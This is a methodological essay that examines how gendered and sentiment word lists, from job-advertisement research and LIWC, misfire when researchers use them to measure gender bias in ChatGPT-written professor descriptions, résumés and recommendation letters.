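People usually defend rough word lists by saying that their errors cancel out in a large sample, and some evidence supports this. Reagan and colleagues also used the lexicons to classify 2,000 film reviews as positive or negative. They scored each lexicon by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Despite its bad stems, MPQA scored 0.66, slightly better than labMT (0.63) and well ahead of LIWC (0.53). When they pooled ten reviews of the same kind, or about 6,500 words, both MPQA and LIWC were right 90% of the time.

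The formula for the graph shows when this defence holds. If a lexicon gets a word's score wrong by e, the error adds e(p₂ − p₁) to the difference between the texts. As with the stock phrases, this is zero only if the word is equally common in both texts, however large the sample. Errors from different words can also offset one another, but they won't necessarily do so.

"Mar*" also matches "married" and "marriage". This probably did little harm in the film reviews, because people get married in both good and bad films. It did far more harm in the Society section, where marriage is the subject.

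A lexicon can give a result with the wrong sign even in a large sample. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* compared the language of tweets with survey results from 1,208 American counties. Counties that used more of LIWC's positive emotion words reported lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21. The correlation for labMT, which has no stems, was −0.27, so avoiding stems was not enough. A lexicon restricted to less ambiguous words correlated in the expected direction.

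The same condition applies when comparing how a language model writes about women and men. If its biographies of women mention marriage more often, they will score as more negative on MPQA.

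## A list made for job advertisements, applied to chatbot text

Studies of gender bias often count words that fit stereotypes of men and women, instead of positive and negative words. One influential list, with 42 "masculine" and 40 "feminine" entries, comes from *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011), which used it to examine whether the wording of advertisements helps to keep women out of jobs held mostly by men. Other researchers have since counted these entries, or longer and translated versions of them, in texts unrelated to recruitment, including ChatGPT's descriptions of professors.

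### Where the entries came from

Gaucher and colleagues drew on other psychologists' published lists of masculine and feminine character traits (1974 to 1990) and of agentic and communal words (2000 and 2004). Their masculine list includes "ambitio\*", "compet\*", "independen\*" and "lead\*". The feminine list includes "compassion\*", "respon\*", "support\*" and "understand\*". Fifty of the 82 entries are stems, and the researchers used LIWC to count matches.

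The list uses wildcards inconsistently. "Logic" and "confident" have none, so "logical" and "confidence" don't count, although "self-confidence" does because it has a separate entry. The published list also misspells "impulsive" as "implusive". If the file that LIWC used had the same misspelling, that entry could not match "impulsive" in an advertisement.

These omissions probably exclude few matches, and the broad stems matter more. "Respon\*" is presumably meant to capture traits such as being responsive or responsible, but it also counts "response", "respondent" and "responsibilities", which don't describe anyone's character.

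### Advertisements and their readers

Gaucher and colleagues compared real advertisements in two of their five studies. The first used 493 advertisements for 11 occupations from two Canadian job sites. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for jobs held mostly by men, such as plumber and engineer, and 0.70% for jobs held mostly by women, such as nurse and bookkeeper. The second used 3,640 advertisements for student placements at the University of Waterloo. Masculine words made up 1.12% of the text for faculties with mostly male students and 0.91% for the others. Neither study found a reliable difference in feminine words.

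These averages are a poor guide to any single advertisement. The gap on the job sites was 0.40 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random advertisement for a "male" job would have a higher masculine score than a random one for a "female" job about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the student placements, the figure would be about 57%.

Some of the gap may also reflect the work itself. Programmers analyse things, and "analy\*" is on the masculine list. The feminine list includes "child\*", which matches the job title "early childhood educator" every time it appears.

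The other three studies were experiments on readers, for which the researchers wrote two versions of an advertisement for the same job. One version said a hospital was "determined to deliver superior medical treatment", and the other said it was committed to health care "sympathetic to the needs of our patients". When 43 students guessed what percentage of workers in the advertised jobs were women, their guesses averaged 43% for masculine wording and 49% for feminine wording.

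In a further experiment, 63 women and 33 men rated how appealing the jobs were on a scale from 1 to 7. The women gave the masculine versions 4.16 and the feminine ones 4.50. They also expected to belong less in the jobs with masculine wording (3.98 compared with 4.31). The men tended to prefer the masculine versions, but not clearly, and wording had no reliable effect on their sense of belonging. In the last experiment, 118 women each read one version of an advertisement for an estate agent, and again the masculine one appealed less (3.86 compared with 4.34). The women were about equally confident in their skill for the job with either wording, so the difference in appeal probably had more to do with belonging. No participant mentioned the wording as an influence.

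This is good evidence that wording can affect readers, at least when gendered words are frequent. In the masculine versions, 8.4% of the words were masculine and none were feminine. The difference between the two versions was 30 to 40 times as large as the difference between the groups of real advertisements. Each version changed many words at once, so the experiments cannot show which entries mattered.

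None of the five studies tested whether a match reveals bias in the writer. Gaucher and colleagues thought it unlikely that employers chose such words deliberately. They did not test the list on letters, biographies or any text other than job advertisements.

### "Responsibilities" and "competitive salary"

Gaucher and colleagues printed their test advertisements in full, so readers can try the stems on the kind of text they were meant for. Every advertisement, in both versions, has the heading "Responsibilities", which matches "respon\*" on the feminine list. Yet the researchers report that the masculine versions contained 0.00% feminine words, which is only possible if they left the headings out of the count.

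They mention no such step for the real advertisements. If the headings stayed in, they could make up a large part of the score. Feminine words were about 0.6% of the text, or roughly two words in a 300-word advertisement, and the heading would supply one of them.

Other entries match phrases that recur in advertisements for all sorts of jobs:

| Entry | List | Stock phrase | Meaning in the phrase |
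|---|---|---|---|
| respon\* | feminine | "Responsibilities" | A heading for the duties |
| support\* | feminine | "technical support" | A task or a department |
| depend\* | feminine | "depending on experience" | How the employer sets the pay |
| commit\* | feminine | "hiring committee" | A group of people |
| compet\* | masculine | "competitive salary" | Pay in line with the market |
| lead\* | masculine | "a leading supplier" | The employer's place in the market |
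| analy\* | masculine | "business analyst" | A job title |

Some of these phrases are probably more common in one group of advertisements than in the other. For example, advertisements for programmers probably mention "technical support" more often than advertisements for nurses do. Such matches would raise the feminine score of jobs held mostly by men and could hide a real difference in the other direction.

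Gaucher and colleagues took the lack of a difference in feminine words as support for social dominance theory, according to which institutions work to keep subordinate groups out of the dominant group's positions. Under the rival social role theory, people associate each job with the traits of whoever usually does it, so advertisements for "female" jobs should contain more feminine words. If broad stems hid such a difference, the failure to find it would not be evidence against social role theory.

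"Competitive salary" is a less clear-cut error than "Responsibilities". The masculine advertisement for an estate agent offers "a competitive compensation package", while the feminine one offers an "excellent" package. The researchers changed the word on purpose because they suspected that "competitive" might put women off, whatever it described. "Competitive salary" could therefore be a legitimate match in a study of readers' reactions, but it is a false positive if the question is whether the employer wants a competitive person.

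### From a research list to a checking tool

The Gender Decoder, a website based on the list, lets an employer paste in an advertisement and see how many masculine and feminine words it contains. A guide by the University of Oregon describes the result as mainly a tally, but recommends it for identifying "any unconscious/implicit bias" in the wording. The research does not support inferring bias from a tally. The tool can still be useful to an employer, who sees the highlighted words and can ignore one that is a heading. A researcher who runs the same list over thousands of texts and keeps only the totals cannot make such corrections.

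Economists have adapted the list as well. Duchini, Simion and Turrell (2020), in *Pay Transparency and Cracks in the Glass Ceiling*, studied a British law that makes employers with at least 250 staff publish their gender pay gaps. To see whether those employers changed how they recruited, they analysed job advertisements from 2014/15 to 2018/19, replacing the list's stems with inflected words. With inflected words, a count can include "responsive" without also including "responsibilities".

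Matching whole words doesn't solve the problem of "competitive salary", because "competitive" is itself a word the list is meant to count. This could be a particular problem in a study of pay transparency. Duchini and colleagues found suggestive evidence that, in occupations with large pay gaps, the affected employers moved towards more female-oriented wording and also became more likely to state a wage. An employer who replaces "competitive salary" with a figure removes a masculine word without changing the description of the ideal applicant. If the list counts "competitive" as masculine, some of the measured change in wording may just reflect more employers stating wages.

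Another way to avoid broad stems is to count only adjectives. Soundararajan and Delany, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models Through Text Generation*, considered Gaucher and colleagues' list but used 299 adjectives from a newer lexicon, built by asking crowd workers which gender each word suggested. They had four models write sentences about men and women using given adjectives, then checked which other gendered adjectives the models added. The added adjectives tended to match the person's gender, most strongly with ChatGPT 3.5. Counting only adjectives excludes nouns such as "responsibilities", but an adjective can still describe the salary rather than the person.

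### Professors who encourage their students

Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2023), in *How Prevalent is Gender Bias in ChatGPT?*, applied the job-advertisement list to chatbot text. They asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for an article about a professor who had won a prize and for the characteristics of a good professor. They wrote female, male and neutral versions of each request, in English and German, and collected ten responses to each. They then counted words from the Gender Decoder, whose English list had grown to 50 female-coded and 52 male-coded entries, and from a German counterpart with 62 of each.

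Most entries never occurred:

| Entries that occurred at least once | Prize-winning professor | Good professor |
|---|---|---|
| English, female-coded (of 50) | 14 | 18 |
| English, male-coded (of 52) | 16 | 14 |
| German, female-coded (of 62) | 17 | 24 |
| German, male-coded (of 62) | 21 | 12 |

In English, the differences contradicted the stereotype. Articles about prize-winning women used 13 of the male-coded entries, more than articles about men or neutral articles. They also used the fewest female-coded entries, 10. Among the answers about good professors, those about men used the fewest male-coded entries. The most frequent male-coded word in the professor answers was "courage", which appeared mainly in answers about women.

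Each version had only ten responses, and an entry counted as used even if it occurred once, so a difference of two or three entries could easily be chance. The matching may also be flawed. Urchs and colleagues write that they counted every occurrence of a stem in a response. Taken literally, this means they matched substrings, which would find "courag" inside "encourage". ChatGPT probably said often that good professors encourage their students.

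The German results make this explanation more plausible. The most frequent male-coded word in the German answers about good professors was "mutig" (brave), which also appears inside "ermutigen" (to encourage). It seems more likely that the answers in both languages mentioned encouragement than that bravery was the leading male-coded quality of a good professor in both. The researchers published the full responses, so searching them for "encourag" and "ermutig" would show whether the explanation is right. If it is, some of the apparently masculine language about women described them helping students, which is closer to the communal stereotype.

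Substring matching would cause other errors with these stems. "Independent" contains "depend", so it would count as both masculine and feminine. Every answer about a female or male professor included a disclaimer that the qualities were independent of gender, while the neutral answers didn't always include one. If ChatGPT used the word "independent" in the disclaimer, it would have added a match to both lists.

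Urchs and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT used few gender-coded words and described the professors fairly equally. The small number of matches may partly reflect the choice of list, since entries such as "athlet\*", "hostil\*" and "whin\*" are unlikely in praise of any academic. The articles also differed in ways the list could not detect. About half of the male prize-winners were physicists, while the women worked in a wider range of fields. Whenever the prompt left the gender open, ChatGPT made the professor a woman.

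### No difference on the list, but a difference in the text

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, September 2026) shows the same limitation more clearly. The researchers had language models write German résumés for 30 anonymous applicant profiles, using 40 different names for each profile. This produced 1,200 résumés per model, with the same qualifications for women and men. They then counted agentic and communal words with lists from the Technical University of Munich, the source of the German lists that Urchs and colleagues had used, and found no consistent difference between the genders.

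Yet the résumés did differ. The researchers removed the names, neutralised gendered word endings and trained a simple classifier to predict whether each résumé had carried a woman's or a man's name. The classifier was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The most consistent clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered form "Fachmann", and Gemini tended to use "Profi". The classifier could not have relied on the gendered ending, because the researchers had already merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" into one form.

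Leininger and colleagues infer that the models differed in a few word choices but not in agentic or communal language generally. The word counts only weakly support this inference, though it may be true. The researchers present the counts as distributions in an appendix, without a statistical test or a check of the lists against human readers. A list can show no difference between models because there is none, because the list misses most of the relevant wording, or because false matches obscure the correct ones.

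A poor list can hide most of a real difference between groups, even if its error rates are the same for both. Suppose a list recognises 20% of agentic résumés and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.20 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.15, so a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as a gap of 3. Without an estimate of recall and specificity for these résumés, a reader cannot tell whether a null result means that there is no difference or that the list missed it.

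The profiles already listed personal strengths, such as empathy or the ability to motivate others, and the models presumably copied many of them into every version. Those words would match the lists equally often for women and men, but they would also make scores vary a lot from one profile to the next, so a small difference between the genders would be hard to see in a plot of all the résumés together.

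### Two dictionaries, opposite answers

Counting the same text with a second word list can show how much a result depends on the list. Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023), in *Transcending the "Male Code"*, did this with two English datasets for training voice assistants and similar programs. MASSIVE contains commands to a household assistant, and ReDial contains 11,348 conversations about films. They compared Gaucher and colleagues' list with a dictionary by Roberts and Utych, who had asked 175 crowd workers to rate words on a scale from feminine to masculine. The dictionary has a broad version and a strict one, which keeps only the words with the most extreme ratings.

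| Text and word list | Masculine matches | Feminine matches |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, Gaucher and colleagues | 13 | 74 |
| Commands, Roberts and Utych (broad) | 93 | 79 |
| Commands, both lists without ambiguous words | 54 | 12 |
| Films, Gaucher and colleagues | 91 | 4,237 |
| Films, Roberts and Utych (broad) | 1,696 | 10,724 |
| Films, Roberts and Utych (strict) | 989 | 831 |
| Films, both lists without ambiguous words | 1,344 | 1,128 |

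The commands contain feminine language according to one list but lean masculine according to the other. Even the two versions of the same dictionary give conflicting results for the film conversations.

A few words caused this result. "Kind" accounts for 3,801 of the 4,328 matches that Gaucher and colleagues' list produced in the film conversations, almost always in questions such as what kind of film someone likes. "Kind" is a whole-word entry, so these matches did not come from a wildcard. In the commands, "warm" nearly always referred to the weather. The broad dictionary counted "love" as feminine 6,462 times, mostly because people said they loved a certain type of film. Together, "love", "hope" and "kind" supplied about 89% of feminine matches in the film conversations.

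Seaborn and colleagues did not trust these first results. They went through the matches and removed 44 words that they agreed were ambiguous in this setting. Both datasets then appeared to lean masculine, and the researchers concluded that the data contained an implicit masculine bias.

That conclusion is not much safer than the first one. Of the 54 remaining masculine matches in the commands, 25 were the word "dog", which crowd workers had rated as masculine. The researchers suggest that the frequent mentions of dogs and rare mentions of cats may themselves reflect a gendered association, but people may also ask a voice assistant about a dog because they own one. In the film conversations, "man" and "guy" made up about half of the masculine matches, and "cute" made up about half of the feminine ones. The researchers also chose the 44 words after seeing the first results. Their work is convincing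 evidence that the result depends on the word list, but much weaker evidence of whether the data lean masculine or feminine.

### Words that have an effect and words that diagnose bias

The vocabulary may still be harmful. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (September 2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested whether it affects language models as it affected the students. They wrote 20 job postings with agentic wording and 20 with communal wording, and checked them against Gaucher and colleagues' lists. They then had six small models act as recruiters and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidates differed only in whether they were male or female.

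Female candidates scored 6.72 on average with agentic postings and 7.53 with communal ones. For male candidates, the scores were 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. When the prompt included the description without the job title, the gap for women was still 0.69. It disappeared when the models played a job seeker and rated that person's interest.

Much of this pattern could be a preference for recommending communal jobs to women, rather than the penalty for women under agentic language that Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe. In their averages, women scored 0.42 above men with communal postings and only 0.13 below men with agentic ones.

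The models may also have responded to the kind of work, not just the wording. Gaucher and colleagues wrote two versions of an advertisement for the same job, but here the agentic postings were for jobs such as sales strategist and the communal ones for jobs such as patient care coordinator. Even without a job title, a description of patient care shows what kind of work it is.

Even if the wording was the whole cause, the result would show that changing the words changes how a reader or a model responds. That is different from showing that a word indicates bias, which means that finding it in a text makes it likely that the text treats someone according to a stereotype. A word can affect readers without indicating bias, or indicate bias without affecting readers. "Competitive salary" might put off some applicants even though the employer only meant that the pay was good. "Fachkraft" was evidence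 that models wrote differently about women, but a recruiter might not react to it.

The two properties also need different tests. A researcher can test whether a word has an effect by changing it, keeping everything else the same and measuring how readers respond. Testing whether the word diagnoses bias requires texts that careful readers have already judged, so that the researcher can check how often a match is correct. A study that counts "compet\*" in a chatbot's letters and reports the total as bias relies on the word's diagnostic value, which an experiment on readers' responses cannot establish.

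Kitahara and Yamaguchi advise employers to score each posting with the word lists first, and then give it to the model with candidates who are identical except for their group. The word score could flag a posting for its headings and the phrase "competitive salary". The second step uses no word list and directly measures whether the model treats the candidates differently.

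## The nine word lists of the ChatGPT reference-letter study

Word lists are hard to apply to recommendation letters, because a letter describes a candidate but also mentions its author, the job and other people. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) used nine word lists to score letters written by ChatGPT. Two of the lists closely resemble Gaucher and colleagues' masculine and feminine entries. The model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the results are dated, but later studies have reused the method on newer models.

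### Sixty letters for each name

Wan and colleagues ran two experiments. In the smaller one, each prompt gave only a name, gender, age and occupation. For instance, ChatGPT had to write a detailed reference letter for Joseph, a 60-year-old male writer. ChatGPT wrote one letter for each of the 120 combinations of two names (Kelly for women and Joseph for men), five ages and 12 occupations. Every letter for Kelly therefore has a counterpart for a Joseph of the same age and occupation.

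Wan and colleagues compared the two sets with odds ratios. Let m and f be the number of times a word occurs in the letters for men and women, and let M and F be the number of times all the other words in the comparison occur. Then

OR = (m / M) / (f / F)

A value above 1 means the word is more typical of the letters for Joseph. When the word makes up a small part of the text, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates. If 250 of 20,000 words match in one set and 200 of 20,000 in the other, both ratios are about 1.25.

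With only 120 letters, single words were too rare to compare, so Wan and colleagues added up the words in each of nine categories:

| Category | Some of its entries | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | activ\*, force, individual | 1.25 |
| Agentic | confiden\*, force, intellect | 1.18 |
| Ability | talent, skill, analy\* | 1.08 |
| Leadership | manage, lead, led | 1.07 |
| Standout | excellen\*, most, best | 1.06 |
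| Professional | profess, office, position | 1.00 |
| Communal | help, tact, warm | 0.91 |
| Feminine | compassion, kind, trust | 0.85 |
| Personal | home, mother, son | 0.84 |

Eight of the nine categories differ in the stereotypical direction, and Professional shows no difference. Wan and colleagues describe the associations as "significant and harmful", but they give no confidence intervals or significance tests for these figures.

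A rough calculation shows how uncertain the figures are. The 95% interval for an odds ratio runs from the ratio divided by a factor k to the ratio multiplied by k. If matches are rare and independent of one another,

k = exp(1.96 · √(1/m + 1/f))

Wan and colleagues print one complete letter for Joseph, which has three Standout words. If every letter had three, each name's 60 letters would contain 180, and the interval around the Standout ratio of 1.06 would run from 0.86 to 1.30. Distinguishing that ratio from 1 would take about 38 Standout words per letter. For the Masculine ratio of 1.25, two or three matches per letter would be enough, which is possible, though the printed letter has only one. With one match per letter, the interval would run from 0.87 to 1.79. The true intervals are probably wider, because words in the same letter are not independent.

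The agreement between categories is some evidence of a real difference, but it is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because the lists share many entries. ChatGPT also wrote each letter with some randomness, so a second run would have produced different counts.

### What the missing asterisks exclude

Wan and colleagues print their lists in full, with asterisks after only some entries. If a program treats the asterisks as wildcards and otherwise requires an exact match, "assert" misses "assertive", "aggress" misses "aggressive" and "profess" misses "professional" and "professionalism". The feminine entry "compassion" misses "compassionate", and "empath" misses "empathy".

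The Leadership list suffers most. Its four entries are "execut\*", "manage", "lead" and "led", so under exact matching it misses "leader", "leadership" and "manager".

The Masculine list also contains "implusive\*", a misspelling of "impulsive" that appears in Gaucher and colleagues' published list, so Wan and colleagues probably copied the entry from that list or from one derived from it. The misspelling hardly matters, because few referees call a candidate impulsive, but a missing asterisk after "skill" or "lead" affects words that appear in ordinary letters.

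Some changes from the older list are improvements. "Respon\*" has become "responsiv\*", which no longer matches "responsibilities", and "support\*" has become "supportiv\*", which no longer matches "technical support". "Commit\*" has lost its asterisk, so it no longer matches "committee", but it also misses "committed" and "commitment".

If a program ignores the asterisks and treats every entry as the beginning of a word, the missing asterisks do no harm, but new false matches appear. For example, "son" on the Personal list would match "song" and "songs", which could easily occur in the letters for musicians. With substring matching, "son" would also match "person" and "interpersonal".

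Wan and colleagues do not state which rule they used, so a reader cannot reproduce the odds ratios from the paper alone. They released their code and the letters, and it should be possible to find the rule there.

The Standout list has both "outstand\*" and "outstanding". A program that checks each word of a letter once would count "outstanding" once, but a program that searches for each list entry in turn would count it twice.

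### One letter under three rules

The printed letter for Joseph, the 60-year-old writer, shows how much the rule matters. In the table, exact matching still treats asterisks as wildcards, and each word counts at most once per category.

| Category | Exact | Prefix | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Standout | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leadership | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Masculine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feminine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
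| Agentic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Communal | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Professional | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Personal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 15 | 20 |

The Ability score triples from exact to substring matching. Exact matching finds "talent", "flair" and "ability". Prefix matching adds three correct matches, all for the word "skills". Substring matching adds "reliable", "admirable" and "remarkable" because each contains "able".

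The only Leadership match is "led" inside "knowledge". Both Communal matches are also wrong. In one, the letter calls Joseph's clear way of expressing ideas "particularly helpful" in work with foreign clients, which praises a skill, not warmth. The other is "tact" inside "contact", in the closing request to contact the author.

For the Professional category, exact matching misses both mentions of Joseph's "professionalism" but counts "position", which refers to the job that Joseph might apply for. The two other sample letters that Wan and colleagues print in full also end by recommending the candidate for a position. If most of the 120 letters did so and the program used exact matching, this stock ending would have pulled the Professional odds ratio towards 1. The reported value of 1.00 would then be weak evidence that ChatGPT called men and women professional equally often.

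The number of matches for this letter more than doubles from the strictest rule to the loosest, so the nine odds ratios could change considerably, and not necessarily in the same direction. This does not show that one rule would give a larger gender difference than another. An error that affects both sets of letters equally mostly shrinks the difference, as with the stock phrases above.

The Agentic list also has no entry for leaders. Wan and colleagues open their paper with two paragraphs about students, and use the one about Joseph to show how ChatGPT presents men as agentic. It mentions "leadership skills" and calls Joseph "a natural leader" and a role model, but none of its words match the Agentic list under any of the three rules. Prefix matching against the Leadership list finds both "leadership" and "leader", while exact matching finds neither.

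The same paragraph does get two Masculine matches under exact matching, from "actively" and "activities". The activities are extracurricular ones such as volunteering for community service, which is closer to the communal stereotype. The lists do better on the paragraph about Kelly, where "interpersonal" occurs twice, both times describing how well Kelly gets on with people.

### When the word describes someone else

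The word "confidently" is the only Agentic match and the only Masculine match in the long letter for Joseph. It appears in the sentence "I can confidently say that he is one of the finest writers", so both scores come from a description of the letter's imaginary author rather than of Joseph.

Changing the matching rule cannot fix this error, because "confiden\*" is supposed to match words like "confidently". Finding the error requires checking who is confident. It may also be common, because "I can confidently say" is a stock phrase in recommendation letters.

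Suppose the set of 60 letters for Joseph and the set of 60 for Kelly each contain 20 words that present the candidate as agentic, and "I can confidently say" occurs in 39 of Joseph's letters and 30 of Kelly's. Counting "confidently" as an agentic word brings the totals to 59 and 50, a ratio of 1.18, equal to the reported odds ratio for the Agentic category. In this example, the letters present both candidates as equally agentic, and the whole difference comes from the letter writer's choice of phrase.

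Such a difference might still matter, because a letter whose author sounds surer of the candidate could be more persuasive, and ChatGPT would be treating women unfairly if it wrote fewer such letters for them. But that would be a finding about the referee's certainty, and it would require a different list with a different name.

A letter from the second experiment, which recommends an actress with the invented name Kiril Renner, also contains "I can confidently say". Under exact matching, it has four Masculine words and no Feminine ones:

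| Match | Context | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| force | "a true force to be reckoned with" | The effect of Renner's versatility and creativity |
| individual | "a compassionate and socially conscious individual" | A person |
| actively | "actively involved in a number of charitable causes" | Charitable work |
| confidently | "I can confidently say" | The author |

The lists fail most clearly in the second row. "Individual" counts as masculine, although here it means "person". "Compassionate" is not counted because "compassion" has no asterisk. Prefix matching would add one Feminine match and keep the four Masculine ones. The letter also calls Renner a devoted mother, which raises the Personal score but not the Feminine one.

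"Force" is more debatable. The idiom presents Renner as formidable, which a careful reader might accept as agentic. In Wan and colleagues' second experiment, "force" was among the ten nouns most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women, along with "trailblazer" and "icon". "Kind", which is on both the Feminine and Communal lists, was among the ten adjectives most typical of letters for men. The lists thus assign some words to one gender that ChatGPT, at least in that experiment, used more often for the other.

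Wan and colleagues used the nine lists again to select the stereotyped words among the most typical ones. They then tested whether those words were associated with male and female names, or with careers and families, in a mathematical representation of word meaning. The associations fitted the stereotype. But the test excluded any stereotyped word missing from the lists and could include ambiguous words such as "force".

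### The same method on newer models

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used a shorter version of the Kelly and Joseph prompts to test whether a questionnaire designed to measure sexism in people predicts how a language model writes. Each model wrote 24 letters for each name in each of five runs. They counted words from five lists and averaged the five odds ratios, each set up so that a value above 1 means stereotyped language. Across 16 models, the questionnaire scores and the letter scores were negatively correlated.

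Unlike Wan and colleagues, they state their matching rule, which is prefix matching for every entry. This prevents "tact" from matching "contact", but very short entries can still produce false matches. Their agentic list includes "do", which in the long letter for Joseph would match "doubt" in "I have no doubt", which is about the letter's writer, and "do" in "please do not hesitate", which is addressed to the reader.

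A more serious problem is that the study's communal list includes "him" and "her" but not "his". "Her" is the feminine form of both "him" and "his", so "I recommend him", "I recommend her" and "her work" all count as communal, but "his work" does not.

The letter for Joseph contains five matches for the communal list: "him" twice, and "helpful", "colleagues" and "communication" once each. "His" occurs eight times but doesn't match. If only the name, stated gender and pronouns change, turning Joseph into Josephine, "her" occurs ten times and the total rises to 13. The communal score is then 2.6 times as high for identical praise. If the other four odds ratios were exactly 1, the average would be about 1.3, and the model would appear sexist without having treated the two candidates differently.

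This raises all the scores, since every model uses pronouns. Jung and colleagues were mainly interested in the ranking of the models, which could stay the same if the effect were similar for each model. The effect probably isn't identical, because a model that repeats the candidate's name uses fewer pronouns. The negative correlation may therefore partly reflect how models use pronouns.

One entry on the standout list seems to have lost its meaning when Jung and colleagues copied it. *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation* (Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki, 2007), the source of the list, studied letters for chemists and biochemists and used asterisks before as well as after a string of letters. Jung and colleagues have the entry "est", which presumably began as "\*est" and was meant to find superlatives. Under their rule, "est" must come at the start of a word, so in the letter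 for Joseph it would miss "finest" and "highest" but match "established" in "established deadlines".

Schmader and colleagues define the asterisk as matching any word that contains the letters next to it, which, taken literally, is substring matching. Their list of research words includes "scien\*" and "test\*", so "conscientious" and "greatest" would both count as references to research. They may have meant to match only the beginnings and endings of words, but a program written from their definition would match the letters anywhere in a word.

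*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) adapts Wan and colleagues' nine lists to short messages about energy policy. The revised lists spell "impulsive" correctly and add asterisks to "profess", "compassion" and "help". "Aggress" still has no asterisk, and "assert" has one on the Agentic list but not on the Masculine list. The Masculine list now includes "man" and "guy", and the Feminine list includes "woman" and "girl". Because the prompts specify the audience's gender, a message can gain a match by addressing its readers as women.

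For the nine-category analysis, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large each wrote 16 messages of about 50 words, eight for men and eight for women. The odds ratios ranged from 0.33 to 4.20. Ability words leaned strongly towards women with GPT-4o (0.33) and towards men with Llama (2.66). With so little text, a few words can produce such values. If each gender's messages contain 50 list matches in total, three matches for men and none for women in one category give an odds ratio of 4.25 under Islam's formula, which adds 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Islam acknowledges that odds ratios are unstable with so few messages, and relies mainly on a larger set of 1,320.

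The messages' topic creates further false matches. Each of the three models has a sample message urging older men to support oil and gas, and all three messages contain "independence" or "independent". These words refer to the country's energy supply, but they match "independen\*" on the Agentic list. The GPT-4o message also gets a Leadership match for "energy leadership" and a Feminine match for "supporting oil and gas". Agentic had the highest odds ratio for both GPT-4o and Mistral, which may be partly due to mentions of energy independence. These could be more frequent in one set of eight messages than in the other by chance.

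### The agency result that used no word list

The problems with the lists do not refute Wan and colleagues' main conclusion, which rests on their second experiment. They took Wikipedia biographies and made a male and a female version of each by changing the name and pronouns. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters from these biographies, and Alpaca, an older open model, produced 4,228 usable ones. Wan and colleagues measured agency in the letters with a classifier, a program trained on examples to label each sentence as agentic or communal.

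Both models wrote a higher share of agentic sentences in letters for men than in letters for women. For ChatGPT, the difference was 10.47 times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance. Word-list errors such as missing asterisks or matching "led" inside "knowledge" cannot have caused it. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, a 2024 study that used the same kind of sentence-level measure, also found more agentic language about men in model-written biographies, professor reviews and letters.

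Classifiers also make errors. Wan and colleagues built theirs from about 600 biographies that ChatGPT had rewritten in an agentic or communal style. They held out a tenth of these, roughly 60 texts, for testing, and the classifier labeled about 90% of them correctly. They do not report its accuracy separately for women and men, or on sentences from real letters, so errors that differ by gender could account for part of the gap.

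The word lists and the classifier show a difference in the same direction, which makes it more likely that ChatGPT wrote differently about Joseph and Kelly. But the odds ratios are weak evidence of the size of the difference and of which of the nine traits it involved. They cannot show that ChatGPT presented Joseph as more confident, because the words about confidence may describe the referee.

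## One word, several findings: LIWC studies of ChatGPT letters

The nine word lists used for the letters about Kelly and Joseph share many words. Nine of the ten Agentic entries, including "ambitio\*", are also on the Masculine list, and seven of the twelve Communal entries match words that the Feminine list also counts. If ChatGPT calls Joseph "ambitious", his Agentic and Masculine scores both go up, so one word may look like two stereotyped results. The problem is harder to spot in LIWC studies, because a category can contain hundreds of words and readers usually see only the totals.

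### 1,400 letters from six prompts

Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, used LIWC to compare 1,400 recommendation letters written by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They requested one letter with each of six prompts for each of the 100 most popular men's names and 100 most popular women's names in the United States over the past century. The remaining 200 letters were for two names, James and Mary. Research assistants typed each request by hand in a new browser session to approximate ordinary use.

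The prompts gave only the candidate's name and the purpose of the letter. Two asked for a letter for a research position. The others asked for letters for awards: an early career award, a kind colleague award, an "outstanding biological scientist career achievement and innovation award" and a "hardworking and compassionate colleague of the year award". Kaplan and colleagues expected gender stereotypes in the letters for the career and colleague awards, and no differences in the letters for the research position.

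The researchers compared 28 categories for each prompt. LIWC supplied 22, and they made the other six. Their Agentic and Communal lists came from a systematic review of bias in reference letters. Their Include and Avoid lists came from published advice on which words referees should use or avoid. The last two categories combined Agentic with Include and Communal with Avoid.

Every prompt produced differences. Even the short research prompt produced significant differences in about half of the comparisons, and the prompt for the last award did so in 24 of 28. But their direction often changed with the prompt. The table shows how letters for women's names compared with those for men's names.

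| Award in the prompt | Agentic | Achievement | Communal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early career | less | less | no clear difference |
| Kind colleague | less | no clear difference | more |
| Biological scientist | more | more | more |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague | more | more | more |

Neither research prompt produced a difference in Agentic or Communal language, so the study gives no general answer on whether ChatGPT wrote more agentic letters for men. The two prompts that favoured women were the longer ones, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that length may have played a part. However, the longer prompts also named different awards, so the effects of length and content cannot be separated.

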